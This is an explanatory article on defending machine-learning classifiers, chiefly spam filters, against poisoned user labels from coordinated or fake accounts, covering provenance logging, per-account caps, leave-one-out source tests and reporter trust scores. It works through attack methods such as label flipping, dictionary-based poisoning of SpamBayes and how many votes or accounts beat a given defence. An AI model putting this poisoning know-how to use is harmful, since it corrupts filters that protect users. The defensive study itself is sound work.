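# Defending models against poisoned user labels: provenance, weighting and trust scores

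## What are user-submitted training labels, and how are they poisoned?

A user-submitted training label is a judgement that a user makes about an item on an online service, such as an email, a post or a chatbot's answer, and that the operator uses to train a machine-learning model. Users can produce one by clicking "Report spam" on a message, flagging a comment as abusive, voting a product review helpful, or pressing thumbs down under an answer. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as spam and legitimate mail, learns from examples that are already labelled. A large service needs more of these than any staff could label by hand, and its users supply them for free. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009), Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, most of them at Yahoo, put the supply at many millions of emails a day in a system such as Yahoo Mail or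 Gmail.

A *user label* is a single judgement submitted through a report button, a vote or a rating, and the *reporter* is the account that submits it. A *reviewed outcome* is the decision of a moderator, fact-checker or other appointed reviewer on an item. *Label poisoning* means submitting false labels to change what a model learns. On a large service this usually takes many accounts. *Coordinated accounts* act together on one plan, whether they are fake, hijacked or run by willing people. *Sybil accounts* are many accounts that one party controls and presents as different people. If sixty friends agree to give a restaurant low ratings, their accounts are coordinated, but they would be Sybils only if one person ran all sixty under invented names.

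Label poisoning belongs to a larger family of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines poisoning as any attack on a model during its training. The attack is called label flipping when the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels, and clean-label poisoning when the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. Spam filters are open to both. A spammer can fill junk messages with words that are common in ordinary mail and wait for recipients to report them as spam. The filter then rejects good mail that contains the same words. A defence that scores or discounts reporters can't stop this attack, because the reports are correct.

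### From the button to the model

Gmail is a useful example, although Google has published only parts of the process and some of the descriptions are old. When a user reports a message as spam, Google receives a copy and may analyse it, according to its help page *Report spam in Gmail*. A platform can also record the label's *provenance*: the account, device, network and time it came from, and whether the platform had asked for it.

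Most false labels enter when a reporter clicks to submit one, because clicking takes almost no effort and the platform cannot observe whether the reporter believes the label. The earliest defences therefore act on accounts. A platform can make accounts harder to open, or keep a *trust score* for each reporter, a number that estimates how reliable that reporter's labels are. Barriers to opening accounts have a poor record. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007), which describes Google's defences, reports that spammers were using software to create accounts by the thousand. They had people solve the CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Some of these solvers were paid, and some did not know what they were helping with.

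The next step is *aggregation*, which combines several reporters' labels on one item into a single label. Some products skip this step. In the mail filter that Novell's *Creating HAM and SPAM Reporting Policy* documents, a user who clicks the reporting link in time adds the message directly to the training collection. Large providers are more cautious. Fastmail's *What if "This is spam" really isn't?* tells users who report a message by accident that most providers look for multiple reports.

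According to Taylor and colleagues, Gmail kept running totals of spam and non-spam for each sending address and domain, and turned them into a reputation score. Messages from senders with very low scores went straight to the spam folder. At this stage, a platform can defend itself by giving each label a *label weight*, so that some count for less than others, by searching for accounts that vote alike, or by requiring agreement between reporters who normally disagree.

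The totals also included the filter's own verdicts, so false votes could affect them indirectly. If false votes lead the filter to pass a spammer's mail, its later verdicts on that sender also enter the totals as non-spam, and the original votes continue to have an effect after the accounts that cast them stop voting. This is an inference from the design, and Taylor and colleagues do not report observing it.

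A person may then review the item. Gmail's help page mentions an investigation by the Gmail team for one alert, about spam from a contact's hacked account, but doesn't mention one for ordinary reports. A reviewer's decision can overrule the users' count. But if the platform uses report counts to choose what reviewers see, false votes can keep an item out of the review queue.

The operator then stores the label until the next round of training. Unmarked messages cause problems even without an attacker. Users mark only the filter's mistakes, so the operator has to decide which of the other messages to treat as examples of good mail. Taylor and colleagues warned that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could be labelled as non-spam in the training data. They chose messages using "a number of heuristics", which they did not publish. The defence at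 this stage is mostly good record-keeping. An operator that stores user labels separately from reviewed outcomes, and records who submitted each label, can withdraw an account's labels if it later finds that the account was fake.

In the last step, retraining, the model's parameters change to fit the stored labels, and a false label then affects messages that nobody has voted on. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, recommended three precautions for this step in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018): limiting each user's share of the training data, requiring the new classifier to pass a test on curated examples, and comparing its output with the old classifier's on the same traffic before launch. The comparison can catch a sudden change in what the filter lets through. None of the three protects a reputation score that updates with every click, because those updates take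 effect without a launch that could be delayed.

### Two directions of attack

Bursztein divided the poisoning that Google saw in practice by the attacker's aim. In *model skewing*, the attacker pollutes the training data to shift the classifier's boundary between good and bad content, so that it learns to treat bad content as good. In *feedback weaponization*, the attacker uses the feedback system to get the platform to treat legitimate users or content as abusive and punish them.

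His main example of skewing is Gmail. He wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw its filter off by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that attackers considered the method worth repeated effort against one of the largest mail services. However, he does not say how well the attempts worked, how many accounts took part, how many votes they cast or how long each attempt lasted, and he counts only the attempts that Google noticed.

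Microsoft had sued the spammer Boris Mizhen over mail to its Hotmail users, Virus Bulletin (2010) reported. An associate of Mizhen's defended the messages by pointing out that many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. Mizhen was suspected of having created those users' accounts for that purpose, which would make this an early Sybil attack on a filter, though Virus Bulletin reported an allegation and not a court's finding. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described spammers who instead used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam".

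Bursztein's example of weaponized feedback is a group of 4chan users who, in 2017, left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores to lower its ranking. He also shows a black-market post on using Google to take out a competitor. Neither case shows that a model learned anything false, because ratings can lower a ranking without any training, but both support his warning that people will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users. He advised against building a direct loop from feedback to penalty, and recommended first checking whether the feedback is authentic and combining it with other signals. He added that attackers sometimes put fake likes on innocent people's content, either to hide their own tracks or to get the platform to punish someone else, so the account that benefits from false labels is not always the one that arranged them.

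Honest users can correct missed spam more easily than good mail wrongly sent to the spam folder. Spam in the inbox annoys people, and some of them report it, but good mail in the spam folder mostly goes unseen. Taylor and colleagues noted that many Gmail users hardly ever looked there. This helps attackers in two ways. When the filter wrongly sends a legitimate sender's mail to spam, few real readers vote "not spam" to correct it. And when a spammer's accounts vote "not spam" on messages in their spam folders, few honest users vote against them.

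### Forty reports against sixty votes

In a hypothetical case, a spammer sends a mail campaign to 10,000 addresses, 60 of which belong to accounts the spammer coordinates. Those 60 accounts all vote "not spam". Of the real recipients, 40 click "Report spam", and the rest delete the message or ignore it. The service now has 60 false labels and 40 true ones. If it weights every label equally and follows the majority, it adds the campaign to its label store as an example of good mail.

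The attack needed few accounts because the spammer had to outnumber only the people who voted. Nearly 10,000 real people received the message, but 41 false votes would have been enough to beat the 40 honest ones. An attacker needs fewer accounts when fewer users report, and Attenberg and colleagues found that most users label very little.

Targeted poisoning is also hard to detect from a model's overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that degrade a model on everything from attacks that change its output on a few chosen targets. Label flipping may need a large share of the training data to do general damage, which usually shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy. When the attacker controls the labels, a targeted attack can succeed with several poisoned examples, and they call such attacks notoriously hard to defend against. Sixty votes among millions would leave the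 spam filter's overall accuracy about where it was but let through the one campaign the spammer cares about.

Attackers can also reverse the labels to hurt a legitimate sender. For example, a newsletter might receive 40 honest "not spam" votes and 60 false spam reports from a rival's accounts.

### Split votes without poisoning

Honest mistakes, honest disagreement and campaigns by real people can all produce a tally of 40 to 60, so the tally alone does not prove that anyone cheated. Each cause calls for a different response.

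Users often mislabel email by mistake. In a survey covered by Daily Research News Online, 43% said that they used the "Report Spam" button instead of an advertiser's unsubscribe link, believing that it would take them off the mailing list. Others can't tell whether a message is spam. *Shades of Gray* cites a 2010 industry survey in which 57% of the people who had opened spam said they did so on purpose because they were unsure whether it was spam. Many filtering methods had achieved near-perfect results in public evaluations with perfectly accurate labels, but *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008) found that noisy labels could do real harm to their performance.

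Collecting more labels helps when mistakes are scattered, because they tend to cancel out. It doesn't help when people report mail as spam when they mean to unsubscribe, because those mistakes all count against the same legitimate senders. A clearer interface is the better remedy there, and Gmail's help page now directs people who signed up for a sender's messages to the unsubscribe link. Treating these reporters as attackers would discard labels that may be sound on other mail.

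When users disagree about whether a message is spam, there is no single right label. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) studies messages that one user could reasonably call spam and another good. It found, in a large collection of real email, that even an optimal filter does badly on these messages unless it accounts for each user's preferences. Attenberg and colleagues built a filter that does so. It scores a message with the sum of two sets of weights, *w*₀ + *w*ᵤ, where *w*₀ is shared by all users and *w*ᵤ belongs to the recipient *u*. If one user likes mail about a drug that most people regard as a sign of spam, his own weights change to reflect that and the shared weights stay the same. On 3.2 million recorded emails from 400,000 users, the combined filter let through about 30% less spam than a filter with only shared weights, with both set to misfile 1% of good mail.

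They also tested the design against malicious users, but only in simulation. On a public collection of 75,419 emails, they gave random labels to the mail of 20% or 40% of the users, and the combined filter still did better than the common one when it had enough memory. But random labels don't represent coordinated accounts well. In the 40-against-60 case, each false vote moves the personal weights of one account, while all 60 false votes push the common weights the same way. Personal filters can protect recipients who label a lot of mail, but most recipients label hardly any and depend on the common part.

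Organised reporting by real people is the hardest of these to classify, because a group that coordinates its reports may be reporting a post that is truly abusive. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that coordinated false reports against activists and other critics of the government, filing hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against its targets. The network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, and its immediate aim was to get people removed from Facebook. Gleicher does not say whether the complaints were ever used to train a model, but if they were, they would have been poisoned labels.

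Meta handles such networks under a rule against mass reporting. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines the company's better-known category, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, as requiring people to mislead others by using false identities, so it does not cover a reporter who uses a real name. Identity checks will pass that reporter too, so the platform has to examine the reported item or the group's behaviour.

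Fake accounts can acquire some of the features of real ones. The same report describes more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan and left almost entirely idle. Meta believes someone was probably storing them so that they would look old and legitimate when used. Meta removed them as accounts held for fraud and does not claim that they had submitted any labels. But an idle account has no history of bad reports that would count against it, and Meta found these partly through gibberish names and signals left at registration.

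## What can a platform learn from where a label came from?

Meta found the idle Facebook accounts in Pakistan partly through signals left at registration. Submitting a label leaves similar signals. A platform that stores these signals with each label can limit how much any one source contributes, test how a source's labels affect a model, and remove those labels if the source turns out to be bad.

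### Which fields are worth storing

| Field | What a defender can do with it |
|---|---|
| Account and its age | Cap the account's labels, withdraw all of them at once, look for votes from accounts that opened in the same few days |
| Device | Group accounts that share a phone or computer, notice when an old account starts voting from a new one |
| Network address | Group accounts that share a connection (though a university or mobile carrier may put thousands of honest users behind one address) |
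| Time | Find bursts of votes, separate an account's labels from before and after a takeover |
| Page or button | Discount a button that people often press by mistake |
| Solicited or volunteered | Compare the labels that the platform asked for with those that reporters chose to send |
| Later review | Compare a reporter's past labels with reviewed outcomes |

Some of these fields are easier to fake than others. The platform's servers record the account, the network address and the time of arrival, so an attacker can change them only by using another account or connection, or by waiting. Device details often come from software on the user's machine, and an attacker who controls that software can invent them. Sixty accounts that share a device therefore probably belong together, but one person may also control sixty accounts that appear to use different devices.

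Whether the platform asked for a label matters because users who volunteer labels choose which items to label. When the platform picks both the rater and the item, as X does for some ratings of the notes that users attach to posts, an attacker has to wait for a request.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025) with five partners, including the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It advises operators to log where data came from and the path it takes through an AI system, and to keep the log in a cryptographically signed, append-only database, where nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. It also advises them to check that this information is complete before training, and to hold user feedback to the same security standards as other training data. The advice is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors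 and operators of critical infrastructure. It lists good practices but does not test them. A signed log can show that nobody changed a vote after it arrived, but not whether the vote was honest.

The agencies also warn about attacks timed to Wikipedia's snapshots of its pages, which it publishes twice a month at known times. An attacker can add false text shortly before a snapshot, so that it gets in before anyone corrects it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, and suggest freezing edits long enough to review them. A platform that retrains its filter on a fixed schedule has a similar weakness. If every label has a timestamp, the platform can hold back the newest ones until the next round.

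### Removing a bad source's labels

In their taxonomy for NIST (2025), Vassilev and colleagues describe *poison forensics*, in which an operator notices an attack on a deployed model and traces it back to the training examples responsible. With provenance records, the operator can also use a handful of traced labels to find the accounts that sent them, then withdraw everything else those accounts sent.

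Finding the remaining poisoned examples matters a great deal. In *Potion* (2024), researchers simulated attacks by hiding a trigger in 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the images in two standard collections, then identified between one and all of the poisoned images for the defender. Retraining from scratch without the known images healed only 40.68% of the poison, because the new model learned the trigger from the undiscovered ones. A method that edits the trained model instead healed 93.72%. These percentages can't be applied to spam votes, which don't involve a hidden image trigger, but a spam filter retrained on leftover false votes would have the same problem.

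Retraining is also expensive. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), this is why researchers developed approximate *unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining from scratch. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) attacked unlearning with training data designed to force a complete retraining when someone removes it. An attacker with accounts on a platform that uses unlearning could raise the platform's costs by submitting such data and then asking for its deletion.

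A reputation score made of running totals is easier to correct, provided the platform kept the individual votes, because the platform can subtract a fake account's votes from the totals. The filter's own verdicts that those votes influenced are harder to subtract.

### Caps and falling weights

A platform can limit contributions before it knows which accounts are bad, whereas withdrawing labels repairs damage already done. Bursztein advised limiting the share of the training data that comes from any one user or network address. He suggested either capping the number of examples per user or giving a user's reports less weight as they report more. He published no measurements of how well either method works.

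Capping the number of labels per account limits how much of the data a small group of accounts can supply. Suppose 60 coordinated accounts send 200 labels each while honest users send 100,000 in total. The attacker's 12,000 labels make up 10.7% of the data. With a cap of five labels per account, the same accounts supply 300 labels, or 0.3%, and the attacker would need 2,400 accounts to supply 12,000 again.

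This assumes that the cap removes no honest labels, but on many services a few enthusiasts do much of the reporting. If the cap also cut the honest total to 60,000, the 300 false labels would be 0.5% of the data, and 1,440 accounts would be enough to restore the attacker's original share.

A falling weight wastes less of the enthusiasts' work. Bursztein gave no formula, but a simple one is to count an account's first label as 1, its second as 1/2 and its *n*th as 1/*n*. An account's 200 labels then add up to

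1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200 ≈ 5.9,

and the 60 accounts together have a weight of about 353, not much more than under the cap. An honest user's two-hundredth report still counts for something. If the weight fell more slowly, as 1/√*n*, each account's labels would add up to about 27, and the 60 accounts would have a weight of about 1,600.

Neither rule helps when the attacker needs only one vote per account. In the example with 60 "not spam" votes against 40 spam reports, every account voted once, so a cap of five would not have changed the result. The same accounts could outvote 40 reports four more times before reaching the cap.

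The protection also depends on the price of an account. If accounts sold for ten cents each, the 2,340 extra accounts in the example would cost the attacker $234, and at five dollars each they would cost $11,700. Bursztein reported that rate limits give attackers a reason to create fake accounts and route traffic through other people's compromised computers. He called the widespread use of such limits a major driver of the black markets in accounts and network addresses. A platform can also cap labels per device or per network address, but an attacker can get around the address cap by buying more addresses.

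### Correct labels that ruined a spam filter

Caps limit the number of labels, but a small number of training examples can do a lot of damage even when every label is right. In the best-known demonstration, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley used junk mail full of ordinary words to attack SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time.

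SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. If *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of good messages that contain it, the score before some smoothing is

*s* / (*s* + *h*).

Suppose a filter's training data has 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 20 of the good ones and 2 of the spam. The word's score is 0.09, which is strong evidence of good mail. If the attacker adds 100 spam messages that all contain the word, *s*, the share of spam containing it, rises from 0.04% to 2%, and the score rises to 0.83. The scores of common words change less, because those words already appear in a lot of good mail. But one long message can contain tens of thousands of words, and the attack raises the scores of all of them.

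Nelson and colleagues tested this on recorded email with simulated attacks, drawing their training sets from a public collection of 92,189 messages built around Enron company email. In the main experiment, the filter learned from 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Some attack messages contained a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words. A stronger version used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, because these included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training mail, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of good messages. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from a filter with that error rate.

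The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would probably have stopped this version, although Nelson and colleagues expected attackers could adapt to such a check.

The attack messages were correctly labeled as spam in the training data, so a moderator could not have stopped the attack just by checking the labels.

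### Testing a source by leaving it out

Nelson and colleagues proposed to judge each message by its effect. Their defence, *reject on negative impact* or RONI, works as follows:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the available mail as a small training set, and 50 more as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the 20 plus the message under test.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
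4. Repeat with fresh samples until there are five results, and average them.
5. Reject the message if it does significant harm.

Nelson and colleagues tested the defense on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks. Every attack message reduced the number of good messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two values caught every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam. They called the experiment small and preliminary.

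RONI failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker wants to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the target's words and sent 300 messages to a filter trained on 5,000, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. RONI may detect no harm from such messages because the validation mail may contain nothing like the target.

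RONI also suits long attack messages better than votes. One message containing a whole dictionary can wreck a filter trained on 20 others, but a single false "not spam" vote among millions changes almost nothing. RONI also requires at least one new training run for every item. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, IBM researchers Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) dealt with both problems by testing all the data from one source together. They group the data by a provenance field, such as device, account or firmware version. They train one model with each group and one without it, then compare the two on a trusted set, a small collection that the operator has checked. If the model without the group does better, they drop the group and move on to the next.

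Baracaldo and colleagues also described a version for operators with no trusted set, which splits each source's data in half, one part for training and one for evaluation. A bad source could then pass the test, because its false labels in the evaluation half agree with the model it poisoned. To prevent this, the method removes a source's data from both halves while testing that source. In a small worked example, removing the poison from only the training data appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the test would have kept the source. When they removed it from the evaluation data as well, accuracy rose from 82% to 93% and they caught the source. Without provenance, an operator would not know which evaluation points to leave out.

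The main experiments simulated networked devices, and all used the version with a trusted set. In one, ten honest devices and two compromised ones supplied 1,000 artificial data points, of which 200 were poison. Without a defence, the poison cut accuracy by about 20%. The provenance test needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it detected the poison almost perfectly. An improved version of RONI did poorly throughout. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, 150 trusted points were enough for the provenance test.

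The test's effect depended on how much data each device sent. When each device sent 10 points and 10% of devices were compromised, the test raised accuracy from 68.44% to 80.18%. When each sent 50, it lowered accuracy from 85.79% to 83.43%. Baracaldo and colleagues explained that wrongly rejecting a large honest source discards a lot of good data. With 100 points per device, the test stopped helping once half or more of the devices were compromised.

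Coordinated accounts are a harder case than any of these. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work. If 60 accounts send the same false labels, a model trained without one of them still learns the same thing from the other 59. That model is almost identical to one trained with the account included, so each account looks harmless when the operator tests it alone. Baracaldo and colleagues suggested, but did not test, a variant that trains a model on trusted data alone and then checks whether adding one source makes it worse. This might help with coordinated accounts because the comparison would leave out the other 59.

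### Later tests of sources

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, also compared each source directly with a trusted set, and gave it a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. For source *i*, they look for the model whose error rate on that source differs most from its error rate on the trusted set, and call the gap *d*ᵢ. An account that systematically calls spam "not spam" has a large gap, because a model that does well on the trusted set does badly on that account's labels. They then choose weights *α*ᵢ, which add up to 1, to minimise

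Σ *α*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *λ* √(Σ *α*ᵢ² / *m*ᵢ),

where *m*ᵢ is the number of examples from source *i*. The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted set. The second favours spreading weight across sources in proportion to their size, so that the model doesn't rely on too little data. The operator sets the balance with *λ*. A very large *λ* amounts to trusting everyone equally, and a very small one gives all the weight to the closest source.

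In their experiments, the method did better than training on all the data or on the trusted set alone, for every kind and amount of corruption they tried. They did not have to assume that most sources were honest. But each of their sources supplied a fair amount of data. An account that rarely lies would also still have a small gap. If 5 of its 200 labels are false, they can change its error rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

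All of this depends on how much trusted data the operator has. *SAGE* (2026) compares defences that require anything from 100 trusted examples to 20% of the training data. De-Pois, which required the most, used 10,000 images by default, and its accuracy fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the trusted share shrank towards 0.5%. Having no trusted data is worse. In an evaluation that *SAGE* cites, none of five criteria for picking out clean data was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

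*SAGE* also criticises existing defences for keeping only the data that investigations find to be clean. When a platform proves that an account was fake, that account's labels become confirmed examples of poison, so the platform has a reason to remove them from the training data but store them separately. Filtering data is not a complete defence, though, because *Phantom Transfer* (2026) concludes that poisoning can survive dataset-level defences.

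None of these experiments used labels from a live platform. They support judging sources by their effect on a model, but they don't show how often this would catch a real voting campaign.

### Hijacked accounts and small sources

Provenance identifies an account correctly even when the wrong person is using it. Baracaldo and colleagues acknowledged that someone might hack a Twitter account, but argued that the account name would still accurately record where a tweet came from. That is enough for grouping data, but a hijacked account also has years of honest labels from its owner. If the platform tests all the account's labels together, the few that the attacker added can go unnoticed among the honest ones.

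Grouping by more than one field helps in some cases. If an account has voted from one phone for three years and then sends 30 "not spam" votes from a new device overnight, the platform can treat the new device's votes as a separate source. This fails when the attacker runs software on the owner's computer, because the account, device and network address all stay the same. The stockpile of idle accounts that Meta found suggests that account age is also weak evidence, for a similar reason.

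Most reporters also send too few labels for a platform to test their reliability. Suppose a good model disagrees with honest users one time in ten. Then 41% of honest accounts with five labels each would disagree with it at least once by chance, so a single disagreement is weak evidence that an account is dishonest. Capping accounts at five labels limits the damage each can do to the whole dataset, but it also prevents the platform from learning much about any of them.

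The platform can pool small accounts that share a device, an address or an opening date. Sixty accounts with five labels each make a group with 300 labels, which is large enough to test. If an attacker buys accounts from several sellers and gives each its own connection, the platform has no obvious way to pool them and has to look for accounts that vote alike.

### The privacy cost

A provenance log links a person to every complaint they have made, with the time, the device and often a rough location. Activists in Vietnam faced false reports from a coordinated network, and some people in that position also report the accounts that harass them. If the log leaked or a government obtained it, it would show who had complained about whom.

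The NSA and its partners recommend keeping a permanent record of where data came from, but in the same guidance they recommend collecting as little data as possible and anonymising it. They accept that an operator may need to delete old material from an otherwise append-only database. How long to keep each field is a trade-off, because a platform that erases network addresses after 30 days can't use them to link a group of fake accounts that it discovers in the third month.

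A platform can partly protect device identifiers by replacing each one with a keyed hash, a code that is always the same for the same device and that nobody can recompute without a secret key. The platform can still count how many accounts share a device, and a thief who takes only the log can't read the original identifiers. The log isn't anonymous, though, because the code links all the labels from one device.

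Deleting the log doesn't remove a person's labels from a model already trained on them. NIST's taxonomy describes *membership inference*, an attack that uses a trained model to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. Marchant and colleagues note that strict readings of the right to erasure, the legal right to have one's personal data deleted, extend to trained models. To honour an erasure request of this kind, an operator needs a record of who submitted each label so that it can find all of that person's labels.

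## How does a platform score the trustworthiness of a reporter?

A platform that records who submitted each label can check how an account's earlier labels turned out. If an account has reported 50 messages as spam and later evidence confirmed 48 of them, its next report deserves more weight than one from an account with no history. The platform can also test reporters by mixing in items whose correct label it already knows. It can turn either kind of evidence into a numerical trust score and use that score as a label weight.

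### Counting right and wrong reports

A platform could score each account by the share of its past reports that were right, but this goes wrong with short records. An account with a single correct report would score 1 and outrank an account with 98 correct reports out of 100. The usual solution is to add a few imaginary reports to everyone's record:

trust = (right + *a*) / (right + wrong + *a* + *b*).

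Here *a* is the number of imaginary right reports and *b* the number of imaginary wrong ones. The score is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each level of reliability is, given the record so far. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) applies the same idea to online commerce. With *a* = *b* = 1, a single correct report gives a score of 0.67, and 98 correct reports out of 100 give 0.97.

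The values of *a* and *b* matter most for new accounts, which have nothing else on their record. A new account scores 0.5 with *a* = *b* = 1, but only 0.1 with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9. In the earlier example of 40 honest spam reports against 60 false "not spam" votes, suppose each honest reporter has been right 9 times out of 10. The totals then depend on what the attacker's accounts did beforehand:

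| Record of each attacking account | Spam against not spam, *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | Spam against not spam, *a* = 1, *b* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| New | 33 to 30 | 20 to 6 |
| 1 correct report | 33 to 40 | 20 to 11 |
| 4 correct reports | 33 to 50 | 20 to 21 |
| 9 of 10 correct | 33 to 50 | 20 to 30 |

Honest reporters win against new accounts with either value of *b*. But the attacker wins if each account first makes one correct report when *b* = 1, or four when *b* = 9. The accounts can make these reports by flagging other senders' spam, which arrives in their inboxes anyway. The attacker could also win by buying more accounts, and would need 67 new accounts when *b* = 1 and 201 when *b* = 9.

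Strict settings also discount honest newcomers. If all 40 honest reporters were new, they would lose 20 to 30 under the lenient setting and 4 to 6 under the strict one. If ten of them had good records and the other 30 were new, they would still lose 23 to 30 under the lenient setting but would win 8 to 6 under the strict one. So a low starting score helps only if some experienced reporters saw the message. On a service where most people rarely report, a small campaign may not reach any experienced reporters.

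The formula also assumes that an account's reliability stays the same. If an account makes 200 correct reports and then five false ones, its score falls only from 0.995 to 0.971 with *a* = *b* = 1. A platform that counted only the last 20 reports would lower the score to 0.73, but it would also discard most of its evidence about its best reporters.

A reporter's reliability can also differ by subject. Someone who recognises spam well may report every political post he dislikes as abuse. A US patent by Pujara, Ramarao and colleagues (2016), *User trustworthiness*, deals with this by giving each account a separate score for each kind of action and sorting accounts into tiers. The patent describes a design and doesn't show that anyone used it.

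### Testing people with known items

The best-documented use of planted items is reCAPTCHA, a CAPTCHA that more than 40,000 websites used. It showed each visitor two distorted words (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, *reCAPTCHA*, 2008). The service already had the correct answer for one, the *control word*. The other came from a scanned book or newspaper, and text-recognition software had failed to read it reliably. If a visitor typed the control word correctly, the service accepted the visitor as human and recorded the other answer as a plausible reading.

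It then put the readings to a vote, counting each person's answer as one vote and the guess from each of two recognition programs as half a vote. A reading needed at least 2.5 votes to win. In its first year, the service deciphered over 440 million words this way. On a sample of 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles, its readings were 99.1% accurate, compared with 83.5% for a standard recognition program.

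These results come from a live service with a very large number of users, but they measure accuracy, not resistance to attack. The control words came from users. If the first three people to see an unknown word gave the same reading, which neither program had guessed, the word became a control word for other visitors. Von Ahn and colleagues called it infeasible for an attacker to poison this supply with bogus answers, because a program guessing at random would get three control words right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

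That calculation doesn't cover people, who can read the control words. Suppose a group supplies 10% of the accepted answers, can tell which word is the unknown one, and always types the same false answer for it. For about one unknown word in 1,000, the first three answers would all come from the group. The service was transcribing 4 million words a day, so the group could create about 4,000 false control words a day. Visitors who read those words correctly would fail the test. With 1% of the answers, the group would create about four a day.

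Even the larger group could only damage labels at random, because the service chose which words each visitor saw. This is an advantage over a report button, because an attacker who wants to change a particular label has to wait until the platform happens to assign that item to enough of his accounts.

Control items are harder to use for spam reports. People choose which messages to report, so the platform would have to send test messages to their inboxes. A careful attacker can also pass every test by answering honestly about everything except his own campaign. To catch him, the platform would have to use a message from that campaign as a control item, which it can do only if it already knows the campaign is spam.

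### Adding up trust to flag a spam campaign

*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) gives the full rules of a trust system for email. The system runs alongside a provider's existing filter and looks for spam the filter missed. It first gives each reported message a signature that stays the same when a spammer makes small changes to the text, so near-copies count as one campaign.

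The system then adds up the trust of everyone who reported the campaign:

score = Σ trust(*u*), over all trusted reporters *u*.

Trust runs from 0 to 1, and the sum includes only reporters whose trust is above a threshold, which was 0.3 in the main test. The system marks the campaign as spam when its score passes 0.2% of the number of trusted users. With 10,000 trusted users, the score would have to pass 20.

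A new user starts at 0. When the system marks a campaign as spam, it rewards one or more of the people who reported it early:

new trust = trust + *α*(1 − trust).

When a user votes "not spam" on a campaign that the system has marked as spam, it lowers the user's trust:

new trust = trust − *β* × trust.

The main test used *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.5. A user can earn only one reward per day, but every false "not spam" vote lowers their trust. After five rewarded days, a new user has a trust of 0.83. Two false votes then reduce it to 0.21, and the user drops out of the trusted set. When a trusted user starts voting falsely, this rule lowers their trust much faster than the Beta estimate does. It also gives no credit for reporting a campaign after everyone knows it is spam.

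Rewarding early reports creates a weakness, because a spammer knows when his mail will arrive and can have his accounts report it first. Zheleva and colleagues suggested rewarding a random subset of the early reporters. In the test on recorded complaints, they used the simpler rule of rewarding the first reporter of each spam message.

### The test on recorded complaints

Zheleva and colleagues tested the system offline on 30 days of complaints from a large, unnamed email provider. Their sample had about 1.5 million spam reports a day and only 30,000 "not spam" votes. They started with users who had reported spam promptly and had never reported good mail as spam or spam as good mail. Over 20 days, one starting group grew from 2,089 users to 2,558.

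On a typical day, groups this small reported only 5% to 14% of the confirmed spam campaigns that got past the provider's filter. Combining the groups from 20 different starting days gave 34,803 trusted users, who reported 43.8% of these campaigns. The same groups had already reported 40.8% before any growth, so nearly all of the coverage came from choosing good users at the start.

The 43.8% is also the result for the least secure setting, in which one report from one trusted user is enough to mark a campaign as spam. Coverage dropped significantly when the system required more than one trusted reporter. Zheleva and colleagues considered that requirement realistic and concluded that a deployed system would need a large community of trusted users. The 40 honest reporters in the earlier example would not have been enough at this provider, because even with full trust they would have scored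 40, and the 0.2% threshold for 34,803 trusted users is about 70.

Trusted users reported spam faster, sending 92% of their reports within a day of receiving it, compared with 83.5% for everyone else. For more than a third of the campaigns, they reported at least a day earlier on average. This is evidence that past behaviour predicts future behaviour, at least among honest people.

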